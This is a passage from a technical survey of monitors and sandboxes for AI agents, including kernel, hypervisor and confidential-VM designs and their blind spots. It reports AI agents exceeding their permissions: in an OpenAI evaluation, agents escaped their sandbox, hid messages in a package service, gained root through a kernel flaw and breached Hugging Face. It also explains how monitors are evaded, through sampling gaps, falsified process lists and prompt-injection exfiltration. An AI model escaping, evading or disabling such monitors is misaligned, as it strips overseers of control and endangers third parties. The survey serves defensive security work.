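KVM usually divides a core's time among processes according to their weights. This leaves no time idle while any process has work, but it guarantees each process only a proportion of the core. An operator who needs the monitor to finish within a time limit can give its process a deadline reservation, as on any Linux system. *Guillotine* (2025), a proposed hypervisor for isolating AI models, runs on separate cores from the model, so the two don't compete for time.

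### Monitors for AI agents in virtual machines

Several monitors designed for AI agents in 2026 limit the virtual machine to a few outside connections and check what passes through them, without accessing the guest's memory. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all have to use these connections, so the monitor can check the traffic without identifying which of the three the agent used.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each task in a Firecracker microVM without a network card. The guest can communicate only through a virtual socket with three ports, one each for commands, outgoing connections and start-up settings. A program on the host serves these ports and passes each request to a separate "signer", which allows or refuses it and signs a record of the decision. If the agent tries to connect to a server that is not on the approved list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person's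 approval. Access keys stay on the host, which inserts them only into requests to the servers they belong to. The agent's changes come back as a patch, and the signer allows or refuses each file before the host writes any of them.

The guest has no network card, so it cannot look up internet addresses, and no filter is needed to block those lookups. Ghosh cites an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through such lookups because the network filter did not cover them.

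Tracekit Box also fails closed. It does not start without the signer, and it stops the virtual machine if it cannot save a required record. The first version passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which shows that its functions work but not how well they would withstand a determined attacker. Tracekit Box doesn't record programs that the agent starts inside the guest unless they use one of the connections.

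A monitor at this boundary still has to decide whether an action is harmful, often before there is enough evidence. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, give the example of an agent that follows a set-up guide from an untrusted website and adds a script that runs before every commit. Many projects have such scripts, so refusing it could break legitimate work. Kairos can postpone the decision:

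1. The agent writes the script. Kairos stores it in a temporary layer that only the agent can access and leaves the real project folder unchanged.
2. The agent continues as if the write had succeeded. When it commits its work, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server.
3. The fixed rules refuse to let the key leave.
4. A language model or a person reviews what happened and discards the script.

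Kairos can hold back a network request in the same way if the agent doesn't need the response. If the agent needs the response, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of whether malicious text can take control of an agent, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed about as many harmless tasks as it did without protection (85.1% against 82.7%). When the monitor refused everything its rules did not clearly allow, security was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. The reviewing model therefore keeps the agent useful, but an attacker can try to deceive the model. Hempel and colleagues guarantee only that nothing leaves unless the monitor releases it, and they assume that the agent cannot escape from the virtual machine.

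Kairos adds about 1.9 ms to each file operation and 1.2 ms to each network request. These delays hardly matter when the model takes seconds to reply. But if a compilation opened two million files in the monitored project folder, one after another, Kairos would add 3,800 s, or more than an hour, while ContractWarden's hooks would add half a second. Temporary files inside the guest do not pass through Kairos, so a compilation can avoid much of this delay by working on a local copy.

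Both systems trust the host completely. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the agent and the monitor in separate confidential virtual machines. Trusted firmware connects them through shared memory that the host cannot read. The monitor's machine handles all the agent's files and network connections and holds the real access keys. It sends its records to an outside ledger that nobody can rewrite, and opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has confirmed the record. File operations do not wait for this confirmation.

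No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues estimated the slowdown on a development board that imitates those features in software. File performance and the delay for short network messages worsened by less than 15%, but data moved 51–70% more slowly between the two machines than between programs in the same machine.

Airlock's host still controls when each virtual machine runs, so it can delay or stop the monitor. The agent's files and connections then stop responding, because they depend on the monitor's virtual machine. But programs already in the agent's memory can keep computing as long as the host gives them processor time.

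## What a kernel or hypervisor monitor cannot see

The lower a monitor runs, the harder it is for an agent to interfere with, but the less directly it can observe what the agent is doing. In an example from *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for systems that check agents' actions before they take effect, a user asks an agent to summarize third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database, then prepares an email to an outside partner with the subject "Customer Data". Suppose it also attaches a 2 MiB file of customer records.

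### One email at three levels

At the tool call, the email is structured text that names the tool, the operation ("send"), the recipient, the subject and the attachment, so a monitor can check the recipient's address against a list of the company's domains. In Errico's format, the request also includes the identities of the user and the session, the user's original words, the earlier database query, and labels marking the data as personal and confidential.

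When a mail program sends an attachment, a monitor on system calls records that the program opened a file, read it in perhaps 32 pieces of 64 KiB, connected to a network address and wrote data to the connection. The kernel can supply the file's path, the process number and the server's address. But mail programs normally encrypt the message before they pass it to the kernel, so the monitor cannot read the recipient or the subject. A program that uploads a backup makes much the same calls.

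A hypervisor monitor reads the guest's memory as numbered pages. A 2 MiB email attachment fills 512 pages of 4 KiB, which may be scattered across memory, and nothing in a page identifies the file it belongs to. If the file is already in the guest's memory, the guest can read it without causing a VM exit. The unencrypted email is also in memory for a short time, so the monitor can read it, but it has no simple way to tell which bytes are the recipient's address.

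| Question | Tool call | System call | Memory page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which file? | the name in the request | path and inode | only through the guest kernel's records |
| Who receives it? | the recipient's email address | the mail server's network address | the server's network address, from outgoing packets |
| What did the user ask for? | available if the harness passes it on | not available | not available |
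| What if a script sends the file instead? | no email call to check | the same kinds of calls | the same kinds of traces |

The last row is the reason to monitor at a lower level at all. The other three show the semantic gap, the difference between what a low-level monitor observes and what the action means. *SoK* (Jain, Baig and colleagues, 2014), a survey of methods for inspecting a virtual machine from outside, divides the problem into an engineering challenge and a security challenge. The engineering challenge is to recover the missing meaning from raw bytes. The security challenge is that the monitor does this using data structures that the guest can change.

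### Relying on the guest's own records

To list the processes in a Linux guest, a monitor in the hypervisor has to find the kernel's record of each one. It starts at a known address, follows the pointers from one record to the next, and reads the name and user ID at fixed positions in each. In Linux 3.10, each process record had more than 50 fields. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 records of all kinds, of 231 types, in the core of one running kernel.

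A new kernel version comes out every two or three months and may move these fields. A different compiler may move them too. A monitor with an outdated layout can then read part of a pointer as a user ID, so researchers have built tools that derive the layouts from the kernel's source code or from a trusted copy of the running system. Jain and colleagues think existing tools address the engineering challenge.

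The survey found no answer to the security challenge. Every solution it covered assumed that the guest kernel was benign, although people usually inspect a guest from outside because its kernel may be compromised. An intruder who controls the guest kernel can run a process and leave it off the process list, so the monitor reads a list that is well formed but incomplete.

A monitor can look for processes missing from the kernel's list by searching all of memory for data that resembles a process record, or by checking whether the page tables in use belong to a listed process. Some tools recognize records only by features that an intruder cannot alter without crashing the guest kernel. This finds every genuine record but can also match unrelated bytes. None of these methods detects malicious code running inside a legitimate process, because that process is on the list.

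The protected monitor that Sharif and colleagues placed inside the guest has the same weakness, because it still reads the guest kernel's own process list. Making the kernel's code read-only does not solve this, because the list is data that the kernel has to keep changing.

This matters more when an AI agent has administrator rights. Without them, the agent can alter the guest kernel's records only by exploiting a flaw, so the monitor can normally rely on those records. But one reason to move the monitor to the hypervisor was to let the agent have administrator rights, which it can use to make the records unreliable. Tracekit Box and Kairos avoid the problem by checking requests that leave the guest instead of reading its memory.

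### Events between two readings

Reading memory at intervals can also miss events altogether. Suppose a monitor reads memory every *T* seconds and an event leaves traces there for *d* seconds, where *d* is less than *T*. If the event starts at a random moment, the probability that a reading falls within it is

P(caught) = d / T

A monitor that takes one reading per second has a 10% chance of catching an event that lasts 0.1 seconds. If ten such events occur independently, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one. That may be enough to detect a program that keeps misbehaving, but not to stop a single upload.

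Reading memory ten times a second instead of once would catch every 0.1-second event, but it would take ten times as much processor time. Jain and colleagues report that one search of kernel memory takes from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, depending on the tool. At 50 ms per search, one search per second uses 5% of a processor core, and ten use 50%. A tool that takes minutes per search can find only long-lasting changes.

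The formula also assumes that the event's timing is independent of the readings. If a program can predict the readings, it can act between them, and the probability drops to zero. Irregular intervals make prediction harder, but for events shorter than the shortest interval, the average probability is still *d* divided by the average interval.

Frequent readings can cause false alarms. The guest's kernel has to change several pointers to add a process to its list, and if the monitor reads the list partway through, the list looks corrupted. The monitor can wait to see whether the problem persists, but this makes it more likely to dismiss a real but brief event. It can instead read only when no processor is running the guest's kernel code, but this requires interrupting the guest.

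An event-driven monitor avoids the sampling problem. An LSM hook runs every time a program opens a file, however briefly, though a full buffer may still drop the record later. The nearest equivalent in the hypervisor is to make a page read-only, so that any attempt to write to it causes a VM exit. All the systems in the survey that could prevent a violation used synchronous checks, while those that searched memory at intervals could only detect one afterwards.

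Page permissions apply to a whole page, and the kernel often stores sensitive data next to data that changes constantly. Lares protected certain function pointers in the guest kernel that shared pages with file sizes and modification times, so ordinary updates also triggered checks and slowed the guest considerably. Intercepting every write to memory would be far too slow, and it could still miss a violation that only becomes apparent after several writes.

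A monitor in the hypervisor can intercept every packet of an outgoing email, but the packets are encrypted. The readable message is in memory only briefly, so a monitor that reads memory once a second will often miss it.

### Linking the model's messages to kernel events

Some recent monitors obtain the meaning from the agent's conversation with the model and the actions from the kernel. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

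1. An eBPF program attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses and copies messages to and from the model while they are unencrypted.
2. Other eBPF code records when programs start, open files or connect to the network. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that the agent did not start, directly or indirectly.
3. A user-mode program links each event to a reply from the model. It uses three clues: the process descends from the agent, the event follows the reply within a window of 100–500 ms, and the event's file name, web address or command appears in the reply.
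4. A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task.

In the email example, the model's reply contains the recipient and the attachment's name. If the agent's process opens a file with that name 50 ms later and then connects to a mail server, AgentSight can link both events to the reply.

In one test, a software project's instructions led an agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model rated them as an attack with high confidence. One successful case doesn't show how often the system would raise false alarms. The second model also works asynchronously, so it can flag an attack after the file has already been sent.

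AgentLoupe, which numbers each exchange between agent and model, addresses cases where AgentSight's clues fail. Suppose an agent writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so the new process does not descend from the agent, and the 500 ms window has long since closed. AgentLoupe stores the exchange's number with the script's inode. The new process and any connection it opens inherit that number.

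Bao and colleagues tested this with a script that opened a connection after such a delay, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the exchange that had produced the script. In a second test, one session of an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a project file, a later session read the file and followed the instruction, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions. AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a fresh number and records a link to the old one, so that one number doesn't spread to everything the agent does.

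| Task | AgentSight, original measurement | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without passing numbers on | AgentLoupe, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The percentages are increases in completion time. The first column averages three runs, and the others average five runs on a different machine with different projects. The number of turns the model takes also varies, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. The clearest result is for compilation, where almost all of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from passing the numbers between processes and files.

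Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often AgentLoupe misses a link or creates a false one. They inferred from AgentSight's design that it would fail in their two test cases, and left a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

Both systems copy the messages from a library that runs in user mode, inside the controlled process, so the messages have less protection than the record of system calls. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries that AgentSight observes as "tamper-proof", which is too strong for the messages. If a program uses a different encryption library, the monitor has to attach to that one too, or it gets only the kernel events.

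### Decisions that depend on context

Even a complete record of events may not be enough to decide whether an action is acceptable. AARM sorts the difficult cases into four categories:

| Category | Example | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | deleting the company's main database | a fixed rule |
| Context-dependent deny | emailing an outside partner after reading customer data | earlier actions and the user's request |
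| Context-dependent allow | deleting records after the user asked the agent to clean up test data | the user's request |
| Context-dependent defer | replacing access keys outside the usual maintenance hours | further information or a person's decision |

Errico argues that a monitor in the kernel can enforce the first category on its own, because a fixed rule can block a network address or a file path, but not the other three. Those decisions depend on what the action means and what happened earlier in the session, which he considers unavailable at the system call. Vendors therefore may not claim compliance with AARM for a product that relies on kernel monitoring alone. He recommends such monitoring as a backstop and rates it highest of his four architectures for resistance to bypass. The ratings are his judgement and do not come from tests.

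A kernel monitor cannot see the user's request without information from the application, but it can track some of the session's history. Errico overstates the limit in writing that, without such information, the kernel cannot determine whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files. ContractWarden does much of this inside the kernel with its `no_egress` setting, which cuts off the network for any process that has opened a marked file.

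ContractWarden has no information about why the agent is sending the email. If the agent had to open the marked customer file to write the sales summary, the hook would block both the summary to the leadership and the customer list to the partner. Telling the two emails apart requires the user's request and the contents of the message.

Checks that can use the user's request and the conversation are easier to bypass than a kernel or hypervisor monitor. A check built into the agent's software has access to the request and the whole conversation, but AARM treats that software as potentially compromised. A gateway between the agent and its tools is harder to bypass than a built-in check, but it does not cover shell commands or local files, and it receives the user's request only if another program passes it on.

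Combining a gateway with a kernel hook can cover both weaknesses. The gateway blocks the email because the recipient is outside the company and the session has read personal data. The kernel hook blocks every network connection except the one to the gateway, so a script cannot send the file directly. The hook needs only this fixed rule. But it lets through anything addressed to the gateway, so the protection depends on the gateway correctly deciding what to block.

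### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents escaped their isolated environment through an internal software-package service that they were permitted to reach. A kernel rule that checked only the destination would have allowed those connections along with ordinary package downloads.

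Other signals did reach OpenAI's staff, some of them weeks before the break-in of 11–13 July.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent exchanging messages through the package service, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of network ports, which responders traced to agents in an evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
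| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual identity-related requests | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

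Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the May observation and the 27 June alert among the warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI describes them more cautiously, but accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The alert of 27 June shows how the semantic gap can also affect people. The tool detected the scan correctly, and the responders found that the agents were using the package service as a message board. But the evaluation tested hacking skills, so the port scan may have looked like part of the task and the alert may have seemed harmless. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board or did not recognize its importance.

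By 19 July, the agents had also reached parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to gain administrator rights on the machine hosting their container. The same day, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster and required all workloads of this type to run in microVMs.

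OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, to training and evaluations. It claims the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the written reasoning can reveal why a model is scanning ports, which a port-scan alert does not show. But this is the company's own estimate, and it revised the system after it knew what had happened.

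An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

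## Attack surface that remains when the monitor is in the kernel

All kernel code shares one address space and one set of privileges, so the kernel flaw that the agents exploited in the OpenAI incident could also have endangered a monitor in that kernel. Even a flaw in a network protocol that nobody on the machine uses can be enough to disable a bug-free monitor. Cui and colleagues exclude this case for Agent-Warden by assuming that the kernel, the eBPF verifier and the program that loads the monitor are trustworthy.

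The damage depends on the type of flaw. If a flaw only crashes the kernel, the monitor and the agent's programs stop together. If it reveals kernel memory, it may expose the monitor's keys or rules. The most serious flaws let a program write to kernel memory or run its own code in kernel mode, and so switch off any check. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could break out of containers in all the tasks. The tasks relied on known flaws and faulty settings that the researchers had planted.

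### Ways into the kernel

Kernel updates fix known flaws, but each attack route also has defences that work against flaws nobody has found yet. Severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| Way in | Example of a flaw | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls | Copy Fail, in the kernel's encryption interface, severity 7.8 | filter the system calls | flaws behind the calls that the agent needs |
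| Drivers | Intel's i915 graphics driver | keep the device out of the agent's container | tasks that need the device |
| File systems and networking | SMC-D, a network protocol, severity 7.8 | withhold network administration rights, block unused modules | ordinary files and connections |
| The eBPF verifier | a flaw in Linux 4.4 to 4.14 | let only privileged programs load eBPF code | a takeover of the monitor's own loader |
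| Administrator rights | no flaw needed | remove capabilities, require signed modules, switch on lockdown | any process that still holds the rights |

An agent needs no special rights to make a system call, and some calls lead to large parts of the kernel that few programs use. Copy Fail is a flaw in a module that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code. According to LinuxBot's *Ubuntu Security Update USN-8499-1*, a copy of Ubuntu's notice, a local attacker could use the flaw to gain higher privileges and possibly escape from a container. Red Hat's *fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back* describes four major flaws that appeared within about two weeks. They were in different parts of the kernel, but all affected its cached copies of files, so the article treats them as one systemic problem.

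Linux can limit the system calls a process may make with a filter called seccomp. Programs that the process starts inherit the filter and cannot remove it. Seccomp checks only the system call's number and the values in the processor's registers, so it can refuse a whole type of socket but cannot read a file path, which is in the program's memory. Allowing or blocking access to particular files still requires an LSM hook.

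A filter also has to let the agent work. *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported a flaw in the kernel's local sockets, rated 7.8 for severity, that could let a program in a container gain administrator rights on the host. Blocking local sockets is rarely practical because so many ordinary programs use them.

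Graphics drivers matter for AI because models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, lists four flaws in the i915 driver that an AI-assisted analysis found and Intel's security staff confirmed. Unless the agent's task is to write and test GPU code, only the inference server needs the GPU, so the operator can leave the device out of the agent's container even if the agent and the server run on the same machine.

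Attacks on file system and networking code can come through data as well as through the agent's own calls. Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, describes a flaw in the code for reading files over a network. The flaw could let a malicious file server run code on a machine that reads from it. The remedy is to update the kernel and connect only to trusted servers.

Old code can become reachable after a change elsewhere. SMC-D used to run only on IBM mainframes, so few people examined it. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, a redesign made it work on ordinary x86 machines, and an AI system from the security company XBOW then found a flaw in it. Developers patched the flaw in July 2026. Linux loads many protocol modules automatically when a program first asks for them, so an administrator should block the ones the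 machine doesn't need.

Exploiting the SMC-D flaw requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability to configure the network. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, advises against giving this capability to untrusted users. This advice is harder to follow on systems that let ordinary users create user namespaces, because a program can create its own namespace and hold CAP_NET_ADMIN over a separate network inside it. The SMC-D flaw requires the capability for the whole system, but such a program can reach another flaw that Alsawaf lists, in an encryption mode for network traffic.

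User namespaces keep a container's administrator from signalling a monitor outside the container, but they also expose more of the kernel to attack. The operator can limit this exposure by creating the agent's namespace in advance, leaving out CAP_NET_ADMIN, and blocking the system calls that create further namespaces. Edera's *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* says that blocking one of these calls, `unshare`, prevents many attacks that depend on user namespaces. Edera sells an alternative to shared kernels, but it correctly argues that no container setting can restore isolation after an attacker has taken over the kernel.

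If the eBPF verifier accepts an unsafe program, that program can run in the kernel. Marchand and colleagues cite a flaw in Linux 4.4 to 4.14 that let a local user gain higher privileges this way. The main defence is to refuse eBPF programs from unprivileged users, as many distributions now do by default. The agent then cannot submit a program to the verifier, but the monitor's privileged loader still can.

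### Rights that can load or remove a monitor

An agent with enough rights does not need a flaw. The capabilities below give different degrees of control over a kernel monitor.

| Capability | What it permits | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | loading and unloading kernel modules | removal of a monitor that is a module, or new code with the kernel's full rights |
| CAP_BPF with CAP_PERFMON | loading the types of eBPF program that monitors use | new programs beside the monitor, and access to the verifier |
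| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | many administrative tasks, including access to other programs' eBPF tables | changes to the rules of an eBPF monitor |
| CAP_SYS_BOOT | restarting the machine or switching to another kernel | absence of the monitor until something loads it again |

An agent that edits code and runs tests needs none of these. The operator can remove them before the agent starts, and the programs it launches then cannot regain them by ordinary means. Linux also has an LSM hook for eBPF requests, so a monitor on LSM hooks can add a second barrier by refusing every such request from the controlled process.

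Linux has a switch that forbids loading and unloading kernel modules until the next restart. If the monitor is a kernel module, an administrator can load it and then set the switch. The switch does not protect an eBPF monitor, because eBPF programs are not modules.

Module signing is less restrictive. The kernel accepts a module only if it carries a signature from a key that the kernel trusts. An administrator could still try to get unapproved code into the kernel by another route, such as starting a different kernel. Garrett (2021), in *Enable hibernation when Lockdown is enabled*, explains how Linux combines three measures against this:

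- Secure boot checks the signature of each component that loads as the machine starts, including the kernel.
- Module signing covers code that enters the kernel later.
- Lockdown disables other features that could let unapproved code into the kernel.

A 2019 version of the lockdown code, quoted by Wysocki (2019), lists hibernation among the features it restricts, along with unsigned modules, raw access to memory and switching to unsigned kernels. Hibernation saves the contents of memory to disk and loads them again later. Garrett points out in *Secure Hibernation in a Lockdown World* that nothing protects the saved copy, so an attacker could replace it and get around secure boot.

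Lockdown has two modes. According to Gentoo Wiki's *Kernel Lockdown*, integrity mode prevents user-mode programs from changing the running kernel, and confidentiality mode also prevents them from extracting secrets. Some distributions turn lockdown on automatically when secure boot is active, but Gentoo leaves it off by default. Integrity mode is often the better choice for a monitor because confidentiality mode blocks a function that many eBPF programs use to read kernel memory, which can stop the monitor from working.

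Lockdown separates the administrator from the kernel, but an administrator with full rights can still stop the collector, change the rules and remove the pin that keeps an eBPF program attached, without putting any code into the kernel. A security system built into the kernel has no unload function, although an administrator may be able to change its rules. Lockdown is also kernel code, so a flaw that lets an attacker write to kernel memory can disable both it and the monitor.

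### What the vulnerability counts measure

Public discussion of the kernel's security in 2026 often relies on counts of CVEs, the identifiers for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* reports that Kroah-Hartman counted 2,308 Linux CVEs in the CVE records for January to June, more than for any other vendor. That is about 89 a week, which is not an increase on the 100 a week he gave for 2025 in *Linux in the Land of LLMs*.

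In July, 432 CVEs appeared on the Linux kernel's announcement list within about 31 hours (Schaumann, 2026, *432 Linux kernel CVEs*). According to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*, Kroah-Hartman replied that a review queue had built up during six weeks of conferences and holidays and that his team had cleared it in bulk. The peak therefore reflects when the reviews were done more than a sudden change in the kernel.

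Counting by kernel version avoids this problem. Developers fixed about 500 CVEs in each version from 6.9 to 6.19, over 1,000 in version 7.0 and over 1,500 in version 7.2, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз*. Many of these flaws had been in earlier kernels for years without being counted. Alsawaf describes one, in code that serves storage over a network, that dates from version 3.1, released in 2011.

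Cybernews gives a much higher total of 5,976 since the start of 2026. It attributes the figure to the security company Depthfirst but doesn't explain how Depthfirst counted. If both totals are right, the kernel's team published about 3,700 CVEs in the roughly twelve weeks after June. The July backlog and the rising numbers per version make a large increase plausible, but the figure from the kernel's own records is safer to use.

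None of these totals is a count of usable attacks. Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often unclear when someone fixes the bug. The kernel's CVE team is therefore "overly cautious" and assigns a CVE number to any bugfix it identifies as a potential security issue. Many of these bugfixes are in code that a given machine does not use. Kroah-Hartman also says that companies such as Apple and Microsoft report only the flaws they rate as high, which makes comparisons between vendors misleading.

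Alsawaf, a kernel engineer at the Linux vendor CIQ, had several of Anthropic's Claude models examine all 481 kernel CVEs published from 1 July to about 23 July to find out how many matter. An initial screening left 267, a reading of each fix left 63, and a deeper analysis of the source code left 27. The models then tried to refute the remaining 27. Alsawaf describes nine in detail and concludes that none is an emergency for everyone, although some are urgent for particular set-ups. The triage cost about $192.

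The triage supports the view that the raw count is far too high, but it is less reassuring for a machine that runs an AI agent. It dismisses many graphics driver flaws because an attacker would need the device and local access. An agent with a shell already has local access, and a machine for AI work often has the device. In some cases, the only reason given is that a fix exists. That is true of nearly every entry, because the kernel's team normally assigns a number only after a fix is available, and a fix doesn't protect a machine that hasn't installed it.

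The triage also focuses mainly on whether an attacker could take over the machine, but a monitor can fail in smaller ways. One of the dismissed flaws could make the SELinux access control system omit entries from its log while still enforcing access correctly. That is minor for most users, but a collector that relied on the log would miss events. An operator who repeats the exercise for a monitored agent should therefore tell the models what the agent can reach and which records the monitor needs.

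### AI systems that find kernel flaws

Kernel developers used to receive AI-generated reports that were obviously wrong. In spring 2026, Kroah-Hartman said the reports had become real about a month earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to his slides, the best models are still wrong about a quarter of the time, so people have to check the models' findings.

The largest search so far comes from OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* describes how it worked:

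1. AI agents searched the security-relevant parts of the kernel and produced more than 2,300 possible flaws in 12 hours.
2. Other agents wrote test programs and reproduced 1,724 of them.
3. Agents ranked the results by impact and developed 1,169 working exploits that gave a local user higher privileges.
4. After removing duplicates and false positives, the researchers had 948 distinct flaws of this type. The models drafted patches, and the researchers reviewed them before contacting the kernel's maintainers.

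The search cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. These are OpenAI's own figures for an unnamed "upcoming cyber model", and TechRadar says the report reads partly like marketing. Maintainers had already patched 61 of the flaws by the time the analysis ended. Whether each of the rest could threaten a monitor depends on the privileges and kernel settings its exploit needs. A restricted container would block some exploits, but an attacker needs only one that works.

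Both results can be true, because most CVEs may be harmless on a given machine while the kernel still contains hundreds of serious flaws. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* quotes a report that most of the newly found flaws are low priority and often in old or obscure drivers. Removing unused drivers and protocols is therefore one of the easiest ways to protect the monitor.

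The remaining flaws need prompt patching, and the delay often comes from the Linux distribution. Kernel developers fixed the flaw in local sockets on 6 August 2026. Depthfirst published its research, with working exploit code, on 22 September, and a day later Ubuntu still had not shipped the fix for any affected release. By then, anyone who read the kernel's public changes could have known about the flaw for almost seven weeks. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reported that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has since moved to a two-week update cycle because of AI-found bugs. A fix that arrives at a random point in such a cycle waits a week on average.

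Faster updates do not help against flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Kroah-Hartman's slides put the mean time to exploit at 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and −7 days in 2026, where the negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before the fix. The slides give no source for these numbers, but if they are even roughly right, a monitor that depends on the kernel will sometimes be exposed to flaws that attackers already know, even when the kernel is fully patched.

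### A user-mode kernel between the agent and the host

Another defence is to keep the agent from calling most of the host kernel at all. Google's gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary user-mode program and handles system calls for the programs in a container. When an agent's program opens a file:

1. The program makes a system call as usual.
2. gVisor intercepts the call and handles it with its own code, which is written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors.
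3. If gVisor needs something from the host, such as the contents of a file, it makes its own request. A filter restricts it to a small set of system calls.
4. gVisor returns the result to the program.

An agent running inside gVisor can't exploit a flaw in the host's encryption interface if gVisor never calls that interface. An attacker would normally have to take over gVisor and then find a flaw in the part of the host kernel that gVisor can still reach. The protection is weaker for an agent that needs a GPU, because gVisor has to pass the agent's requests to the host's GPU driver.

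gVisor also changes what a monitor in the host kernel can observe. The host's hooks see gVisor opening a file and cannot easily identify the program inside the container that asked for it. Rules for the whole container still work, but rules that follow individual processes need information from gVisor.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, propose a monitor for AI agents that combines a user-mode kernel of this type with eBPF programs. They compare four ways to isolate an agent:

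| Container type | Example | Kernel | Compatibility | Interaction with the host | Ease of deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Docker | the host's | high | high | high | low |
| User-mode kernel | gVisor | nested, in user mode | high | high | high | high |
| Virtual machine | Kata Containers | its own | high | medium | low | high |
| Confidential | CoCo | its own, in protected hardware | low | low | low | highest |

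The ratings are the researchers' judgement. To support them, the researchers count 37 CVEs for Docker in ten years (five with a severity above 9.0) and one for user-mode kernels. This comparison is weak evidence. Their source for the 37 lists flaws in Docker itself, so it leaves out flaws in the host kernel, which are the main reason to prefer gVisor. Fewer people may also look for flaws in a less widely used program.

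Lu and colleagues also say that virtual machines are infeasible in cloud environments because of the rights they need. That may apply to a customer who rents a machine without permission to run virtual machines inside it, but platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore already run agents in microVMs.

ClawLess assumes that an agent can carry out sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and will eventually turn malicious. Its rules cover files, processes, sockets and devices, and apply to three "scopes": a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes, the agent itself, and the monitor. Each scope may have no more permissions for an object *e* than the next one:

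P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

The permissions include read, write, append and "visible", which lets the agent refer to an object without reading its contents. For example, an agent could use a password file to log in to a service without the password appearing in the text the model receives.

Rules can also depend on earlier actions. If the agent reads a sensitive file at time *t*, it loses the right to write to outside connections from then on:

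Read ∈ P(file, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬Write ∈ P(socket, Agent)

The symbol □ means "at all future times". ContractWarden's `no_egress` setting has much the same purpose. In ClawLess, a program called an SMT solver checks whether a configuration satisfies the rules. If a developer permits the agent to run a downloaded script outside the sandbox, the solver reports a violation. A compiler then translates the rules into checks on system calls.

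The paper calls these policies "formally verified", but the proof covers only the configuration, not whether the compiler, gVisor or the eBPF programs work correctly. The eBPF programs run at a tracepoint, so they cannot block a call themselves, and the arguments they check can still change afterwards. The sample code does not show how a failed check stops the action. Lu and colleagues report no tests of ClawLess's security or speed.

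Lu and colleagues assume that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they admit that no such software or hardware exists. They exclude flaws in the software that the agent uses and attacks on the processor's internal design, such as Spectre and Meltdown. They also exclude denial of service, in which an agent uses up processor time or memory. The monitor's user-mode kernel is a process on the host and can run short of either, so it still needs reserved resources.

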